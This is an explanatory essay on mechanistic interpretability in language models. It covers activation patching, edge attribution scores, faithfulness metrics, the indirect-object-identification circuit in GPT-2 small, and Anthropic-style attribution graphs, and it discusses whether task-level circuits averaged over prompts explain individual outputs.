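# Per-input and task-level circuits in language models, and the problem of aggregating them

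## Circuits, attribution scores and faithfulness

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. For language models, the result is usually a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Some researchers want a circuit for a single output, to learn why the model answered a particular prompt as it did. Others use nearly the same tools to find a circuit for a whole task. They collect hundreds or thousands of prompts that exercise the task, score each part of the model on every prompt, average each part's scores across the prompts, and keep the parts with the highest averages.

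### The model as a graph

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. This computation is called a forward pass. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then runs the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model studied in much of the circuit literature, has twelve layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part.

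Most circuit work follows the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. An attention layer consists of heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) that work in parallel. Each head reads from the stream at some positions and adds its result to the stream at another, so heads move information between tokens. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, reads the stream at one position, transforms it, and adds the result back at the same position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

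Circuits are possible because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so each term can be followed separately. This gives a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the final output, with an edge from each node to every downstream node that receives its output. GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, input and output), but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges. There are so many because each head has three separate inputs, each with its own set of edges. Two of these inputs determine which positions the head draws on, and the third determines what it copies from them. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is still a small model.

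A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph. The graph's nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, but researchers can also use finer-grained nodes like single neurons or learned features.

### One prompt and its corrupted twin

The most studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to

The natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and generated sentences for it from fifteen templates. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

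The standard metric is the logit difference, the gap between the two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives because it cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as components that make names in general more likely at this point in the sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. However, the difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like an improvement.

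To find out which parts of the model matter, researchers need something to compare the prompt with. For IOI they usually replace the second "John" with a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no longer any reason to predict Mary over John.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters because comparing two prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. Both sentences mention a store, so the comparison misses whatever processes "store". If the corrupted sentence had read "Mary gave an apple to", the right answer would change to John, but a name would still occur twice, so the comparison would also miss components that only detect repetition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, hold that the corrupted input largely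 defines the task.

### Activation patching

With a pair of prompts in hand, the basic experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store what every component puts out.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.
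4. Compare the new logit difference with the first one.

If the difference falls from 3.6 to 2.4, the component contributed 1.2 on this prompt. The same procedure works on a single edge, except that only one downstream component receives the stored value and the rest receive the original.

One can also copy clean values into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer. This can give different results from corrupting the clean run. Suppose a late head needs signals from both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring A or B alone brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to show that corrupting tests what is necessary and restoring tests what is sufficient, so neither result implies the other.

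Patching is one form of ablation, which means replacing a component's activity to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another specific prompt. Zero is the crudest choice because later components may rely on a signal's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They used averages over sentences with three different names instead. This removes information about which name a head is passing on, since that varies between the sentences, but keeps the information that it is passing on a name, since that is constant.

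The choice of ablation also helps determine what the circuit is a circuit for. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer that computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A compiler wrote the program into the weights, so it is known exactly. One edge carries only token positions. Setting that edge to zero makes the program fail, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Even with the program fully known, whether the edge is part of the circuit depends on which ablation is used.

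### From patching to attribution scores

Exact patching needs a fresh forward pass for each edge, which for GPT-2 small means 32,491 passes per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, let z<sub>u</sub> be the output of u on the clean prompt and z′<sub>u</sub> its output on the corrupted one. Let L be the logit difference with its sign reversed, so that a higher L means a worse answer. The EAP score is

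(z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>) · ∇<sub>v</sub>L

where ∇<sub>v</sub>L is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. In words: how far the signal would move if one corrupted it, times how steeply the answer worsens as the signal starts to move.

EAP goes wrong when the gradient at the clean activation is a poor guide to the effect of patching. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 3 as that number goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 3, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

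Hanna and colleagues repaired this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The result is EAP-IG. For a prompt x with token vectors z, and a corrupted version with token vectors z′, the score of an edge e is

s(e; x) = (z′<sub>u</sub> − z<sub>u</sub>) · (1/K) Σ<sub>k=1…K</sub> ∇<sub>v</sub>L(z′ + (k/K)(z − z′))

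Hanna and colleagues use K = 5 steps. In the toy case, if the edge's value changes linearly with the input, the five points fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient of L is −3 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so it averages −1.2. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives a score of 2.4, which is below the true value of 3 but no longer zero.

Everything so far belongs to one prompt. To get a circuit for a task, researchers compute s(e; x) for every prompt in a dataset D of n prompts and take the mean:

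s<sub>D</sub>(e) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i=1…n</sub> s(e; x<sub>i</sub>)

They then rank the edges by this average. Some keep the top-ranked edges. Others start from the output and work backwards, adding at each step the strongest edge that connects to the circuit so far. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally 80 per cent or more, on prompts held back for testing.

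### Faithfulness

"Enough of the model's behaviour" needs a definition. To run a circuit on its own, one feeds the model the clean prompt, lets the edges inside the circuit carry their signals normally, and makes every other edge carry its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit really does the work, the answer should survive. Faithfulness measures how much of it does:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

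Here m is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge is corrupted.

Suppose the margin for "Mary" over "John" is 3.6 in the full model and 0.1 with everything corrupted. A circuit with a margin of 2.9 has f = (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so it recovers four fifths of the margin lost to corruption. Faithfulness can also fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit with a margin of −0.6, which puts "John" ahead, scores −0.2. GPT-2 small has some heads that reduce the margin for the correct name, and a circuit that omits them might reach 4.3, for a faithfulness of 1.2. A score above 1 doesn't make the circuit better, since it means that the circuit behaves differently from the model it should explain.

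A high f is informative only if C is small, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with one or two per cent of the edges. Mueller and colleagues measured f at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the edges to all of them, and compared methods on the whole curve of f against size.

EAP-IG does well on this test, with exceptions. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), Hanna and colleagues found that plain EAP produced completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges, a problem EAP-IG avoided. On IOI, both methods stalled near 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. In the tests of Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG did best on average, and for IOI on the small model Qwen-2.5 it beat exact patching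 by a wide margin, even though it only approximates exact patching. Part of the reason may be that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts. Another possible reason is that both methods score edges one at a time, whereas, as Wu and Barez stress, corrupting two edges together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of corrupting each. Accurate scores for single edges therefore don't guarantee a good circuit, so faithfulness has to be tested separately afterwards.

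One weakness of the test is that its score depends on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance, on an older measure without the baseline term. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit under other reasonable choices. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes, with a median well above 100 per cent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. It fell when they ablated at every token position. Researchers must also choose whether to keep only the edges the method selected or every outgoing edge of any node that has a selected edge. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the second, more lenient practice can inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

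A circuit's faithfulness over a dataset also depends on whether one averages the logit differences and then divides, or divides for each prompt and then averages. For example, with a baseline of zero, the model might have logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 0.67. Dividing first gives 0.5 and 2, which average to 1.25. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit also scored much higher when they divided first. A faithfulness score means little unless one knows the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the order of averaging.

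### Comparing two circuits

Researchers often want to know whether two circuits are the same, and the obvious thing to do is count the edges they share. The Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

J = |E<sub>1</sub> ∩ E<sub>2</sub>| / |E<sub>1</sub> ∪ E<sub>2</sub>|

If two circuits have 1,000 edges each and share 500 of them, their overlap is 500 / 1,500, or one third. The measure works equally well for nodes.

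Overlap counts every edge equally, though, and some edges matter far more than others. The edge from the input to the first MLP, for instance, is often indispensable. The alternative is a transfer test, which measures how faithful the circuit from one set of prompts is on another set. Hanna and colleagues compared the two approaches across several tasks and found that very low and very high overlap predicted transfer well, but intermediate overlap did not. Their circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other", to which the answer is "gems") and their circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

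### One output or a kind of output

An explanation can cover a single event or a kind of event. The scores s(e; x) for the apple sentence concern a single event, GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" on this prompt. The averages s<sub>D</sub>(e) concern a kind of event, the model's finding of indirect objects. Wu and Barez call these local and global interpretation. An engineer who asks why a medical model recommended surgery for one patient wants a local interpretation, while someone who asks how the model weighs symptoms in general wants a global one.

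Task-level attribution scores are the ordinary mean of per-input scores. Rai and colleagues point out that the standard workflow assumes, without testing, that the model performs the same computation on every prompt in the dataset, and that it can return only one circuit even if this assumption is false. The people who build an IOI dataset, for example, decide which sentences count as the same task, but the model may not process them all the same way. If it does, the averaged circuit explains each sentence, and averaging also reduces noise in the individual scores. If it processes some sentences differently, the average mixes the different computations, and a good faithfulness score may not reveal this.

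## The case for one circuit per task

Early work on automated circuit discovery often scored the parts of a model on a single prompt. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), this revealed little about how a model handles a whole task, so researchers began averaging scores across many prompts. A circuit for a whole task is a broader claim than an explanation of one output because it also covers prompts that nobody has run yet. It can therefore help predict what the model will do on those prompts, and it can turn out to be wrong.

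### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small that many later studies have used as a template. A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In the apple sentence, this discards "John" and leaves "Mary".

According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of this work. They sorted these heads into seven classes, three of which match the steps of the procedure:

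- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down where the earlier occurrence was.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act at the last word of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. They pick up the information stored at the second "John" and use it to steer later heads away from that name.
- Name mover heads also act at the last word. They attend to earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

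Previous token heads and induction heads work in pairs as a second way of detecting the repeated name. Backup name movers copy names to the output if the regular name movers stop working. Negative name movers lower the logit of the names they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, and measured how far the average logit difference fell. This gave them the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They also tested what individual heads do, which was needed to describe the circuit as an algorithm and not only as a list of heads. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name's logit was among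 the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. The first was faithfulness, on which it scored the 87 per cent already mentioned. But a faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which one ablates the same set of heads K in the circuit C and in the full model M and compares the damage:

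|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

F is the average logit difference, and the gap should be small for every K. Ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backups took over. A smaller circuit without the backups was about as faithful as the full one, but much less complete.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. Every head passed, though some accounted for only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

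The circuit did well on completeness when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. But when K was chosen to maximise the gap, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. So the circuit is missing something that the model can use. I count this in favour of the approach, since a vaguer explanation could not have failed so clearly.

### Automating the search

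Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the kind of node. The algorithm, ACDC, then starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, trying to delete each edge in turn. It measures how far the remaining circuit's predicted probability distribution is from the full model's, using the KL divergence averaged over the prompts. If deleting an edge raises this average by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

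One test case for ACDC was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had described.

The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. It tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, and its results depended heavily on the settings. On two small transformers with known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison, because the people who made them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

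### What the MIB benchmark rewards

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues scores circuits on how well they reproduce a real model's behaviour, so it doesn't need an answer key. It covers identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so the comparison is the same for all methods. The final scores come from a private test set, where the indirect-object prompts use names and objects that are not in the public data.

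There are two scores. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a method's circuit when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, they are

CPR = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> f(k) dk and CMD = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so zero is the best score. Leaving out the negative name movers can therefore improve CPR while making CMD worse. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining the model.

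On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a random ranking of edges has a CMD of 0.75 and EAP-IG has 0.03. On the harder set of science questions, with Llama-3.1 8B, EAP-IG does worse, at 0.22. A low CMD is weaker evidence about very small circuits, because the area gives equal weight to every value of k. Circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges, which are the ones a person might actually read, take up only a hundredth of the range, so failing completely at those sizes could add only about 0.01 to a method's CMD.

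*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark. One team noticed that some edges help on some samples and hurt on others, so they resampled the data many times and dropped edges whose average score kept changing sign. Together with two changes to how they selected edges, this lowered CMD on indirect objects from 0.03 to 0.02 for GPT-2 small. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, however, it gave a CMD of 0.45, against 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG. Dropping edges whose effects vary between prompts may sometimes remove noise, but it is not a safe general rule.

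### Prediction, noise and length

A held-out test set is used to check whether a circuit still works on new prompts of the same kind. Using the circuit to predict which new prompts the model will get right is more demanding. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

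For each model, they averaged attribution scores over the digit problems and kept the top 1 per cent of MLP units. They then measured how strongly each word problem engaged this numeric circuit by summing its units' attribution scores on that problem. In most models, solved problems engaged the circuit more than failed ones. The answer was almost always wrong when engagement was low, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it was high. The method can be used without knowing the correct answers to the word problems.

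In Llama-3.1 8B, engagement predicted correctness less well than the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, but it carried information that entropy lacked. Engagement accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variance in correctness on English problems, and entropy for 11.9 per cent. In Spanish the figures were 5.3 and 20.4 per cent.

Another reason to average over prompts is that edge scores are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how these scores vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. Even with exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With EAP it often exceeded the mean, so a single prompt's score is a poor guide to an edge's usual importance. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces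 the standard error to a tenth of the mean.

That makes the scores steadier, but the circuit can still change a lot, because a small change in score can move an edge across the cutoff. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts and repeated the whole search, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 across models and tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A core set of edges could still be stable even when the full circuit is not.

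Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and the clean input, including steps where the edge's activation hardly changes. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. With this weighting, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, and they were similarly faithful.

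A task circuit can also be described briefly. One can read a description of seven kinds of head in a few minutes and apply it to any sentence of the right form, whereas explaining 1,000 sentences separately would mean reading 1,000 explanations. The description is short largely because it groups the circuit's parts. In the graph that Conmy and colleagues use, the same circuit has 1,041 edges, and an automated method returns those edges without the description.

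### When the second name is repeated too

The procedure for indirect objects discards every repeated name, so it should have nothing left to output when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues used this to construct harder prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23 per cent of them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one variant, "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, so both names occur twice and the right answer is still "Mary". Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. The table gives the average logit differences that Nainani and colleagues found, with faithfulness (here the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's) in brackets.

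| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The original circuit beat the full model on the new prompts, even though it should have failed on them. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate token heads, so ablating the rest of the model removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit receives only the signal to avoid "John", and answers "Mary". In the full model, both signals are present, and several heads divide their attention between the two names. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject. It is a by-product of the test, and the full model does not solve the sentences this way.

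They next looked for the circuits that the model does use. All 26 heads were still there, and all the original edges still mattered. For the sentences with two Marys, they had to add 10 edges to the original 110 to carry information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. The third "Mary" required another 10. Starting from the original circuit and adding to it favours finding reuse, but when they searched the model for other important heads, they found no new ones.

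When both names are repeated, the model seems to choose between them partly by word order. It did much better when "Mary" came before "John", and one of the previous token heads attended mostly to whichever name came first. The three-step procedure doesn't account for word order. Its parts carried over to the new format much better than the explanation of what they do together.

### Instructions and examples

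Asking for a capital city with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:") instead of an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") changes a prompt more than adding a sentence does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of prompt in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They converted each attention head's output into the words it most favours. Some heads favour words that describe the task. For example, one head in layer 16 favours "cities" on both kinds of capital-city prompt.

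Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a style of prompt if, in at least 10 per cent of the prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list of descriptions of the task. Across 17 tasks, the two styles shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads. Similar tasks also share many of these heads, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the heads do the same job in both styles.

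To test that, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activity on one kind of prompt, scaled it up, and patched it into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions and from examples had similar effects on accuracy, while activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not produce the right answers. The heads also responded more strongly to prompts that the model answered correctly, and boosting the heads' activity corrected some of the wrong answers. So a model can give different answers to two wordings because the same heads respond more strongly to one of them.

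This is good evidence that prompts with instructions and prompts with examples share some of their computation, but how much they share depends on the task. Patching these heads recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of task performance. Other researchers have found a different kind of task signal, which comes from mostly separate heads for the two prompt styles.

### What the task label has to do

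Méloux and colleagues describe the aim of a task-level search as estimating each edge's expected score over a whole population of prompts, using the average over a dataset. This expected score exists for any population, even one that is half indirect-object prompts and half arithmetic, so an accurate average is not evidence that the prompts share a computation. Whether they do depends on which prompts the researcher chooses to count as one task.

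Conmy and colleagues define a task by a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a pattern, and a second set on which the pattern is absent. The task-level view assumes that one computation in the model corresponds to this pattern in the outputs. Wu and colleagues dispute this because they found that different sentence templates for the same task can activate different circuits. Many searches also assume that the computation has only one good circuit, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost entirely separate circuits can each perform indirect object identification.

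A defender can answer the first objection by treating the label as provisional. Researchers already repeat their searches with slightly different prompts, and they can widen or split a task when a circuit fails. Wu and colleagues reply that the possible templates are endless, so nobody can check them all. How serious that is depends on how much the circuit usually changes with a new template. One circuit with a few extensions may be enough if a new template usually adds ten more edges into the same heads, as the second "Mary" did. But if a new template often requires a different circuit, the researcher's label has grouped together prompts that the model handles separately.

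## Explaining one prompt with an attribution graph

Researchers who explain one prompt at a time don't have to decide which prompts count as the same task. One widely used method comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes mostly represent concepts active inside the model, such as "Texas" or "say a capital city", and its edges show how the nodes affect one another and the next token. They developed the method on 18L, an 18-layer research model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024.

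The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and whole MLPs. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so we can know that it matters and still know little about what it contributes. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to break the MLPs' computation into parts that are easier to name.

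### The cross-layer transcoder

This second network is a transcoder. It takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which tokens it promotes. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

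Let x<sub>ℓ</sub> be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y<sub>ℓ</sub> the output of the MLP there. The feature activations a<sub>ℓ</sub> and the CLT's reconstruction ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> are

a<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(W<sub>enc,ℓ</sub> x<sub>ℓ</sub>)

ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k=1…ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec,k→ℓ</sub> a<sub>k</sub>

The encoder matrix W<sub>enc</sub> determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices W<sub>dec</sub> determine what the feature writes to each layer. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

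Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L<sub>MSE</sub> = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ‖ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> − y<sub>ℓ</sub>‖²

L<sub>sparsity</sub> = λ Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> tanh(c · ‖W<sub>dec,ℓ,i</sub>‖ · a<sub>ℓ,i</sub>)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises every active feature i. This penalty depends on the feature's activation times the length of the vectors it writes, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the vectors to compensate doesn't reduce it. Because tanh levels off at 1, the sum over features is close to a count of the strongly active ones. The constant c controls how quickly tanh levels off, and λ sets the size of the penalty for each active feature.

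The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstructions have a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but the same CLT can then be used for every prompt.

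Letting features write across layers makes the graphs shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activate more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapses this chain into features at the first layer. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the CLT graph omits. If the original model also has this reinforcement, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

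### A copy that matches on one prompt

Replacing all of the model's MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. For 18L, the replacement model with the largest dictionary predicted the same next token as the original about 50 per cent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Some of the mismatch arises because errors accumulate from layer to layer.

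A copy that disagrees with the model this often is a poor guide to any particular answer. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each head draws on each position), and the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream before each component reads it.
2. Substitute the CLT for the MLPs. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.
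3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the local replacement model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly. The error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match would be exact with any dictionary, even a useless one, and isn't evidence that the features are right. The better tests are how much of the computation runs through features rather than error terms, and whether the two models still agree when something changes.

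### Edges that add up

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> · w<sub>s→t</sub>

Here a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of s, and w<sub>s→t</sub> is how much the input to t rises for each unit of that activation. The weight w is the sum of the contributions from all direct routes from s to t, which may stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads, but not through another feature. The part from routes that stay in the residual stream, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. The rest depends on where the heads attended on this prompt.

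The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation h<sub>t</sub>, its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold:

h<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> A<sub>s→t</sub>

This works because the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Each MLP output is now a sum of feature outputs plus an error term. With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, each attention output is a linear function of the streams below it, so it also splits into one term per feature, embedding and error. The encoder of t takes the dot product of each term with a fixed vector and adds the results.

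Suppose a "say Austin" feature has four inputs. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight w = 0.5 contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and w = 0.4 contributes 1.2. A third feature with activation 2.5 and w = −0.2 contributes −0.5, and an error term contributes 0.3. These contributions add up to a pre-activation of 3.0. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 3.0.

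Edge attribution patching also multiplies an activation by a gradient, but it needs a corrupted prompt and only estimates the effect of a change. An attribution graph needs no second prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the graph's direct effects are exact, though they leave out any effect a feature has on where the attention heads attend. They are exact only in the local replacement model, which may respond to changes differently from the original model.

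### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into the same target. In the example, the absolute inputs to "say Austin" add up to 4, so the "Texas" feature's share is 2 / 4, or 0.5. If "say Austin" in turn has a share of 0.4 in the logit for "Austin", the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

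B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)<sup>−1</sup> − I

where N covers paths of one step, N² paths of two steps, and so on.

Researchers then keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, and the edges that account for 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. On one prompt about an acronym, the default node threshold of 80 per cent left 55 nodes, and raising it to 95 per cent left 236.

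Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that originates at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. For the 18L graph of "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", completeness is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61. So about two fifths of the influence on the output originates at error terms, which nobody can interpret.

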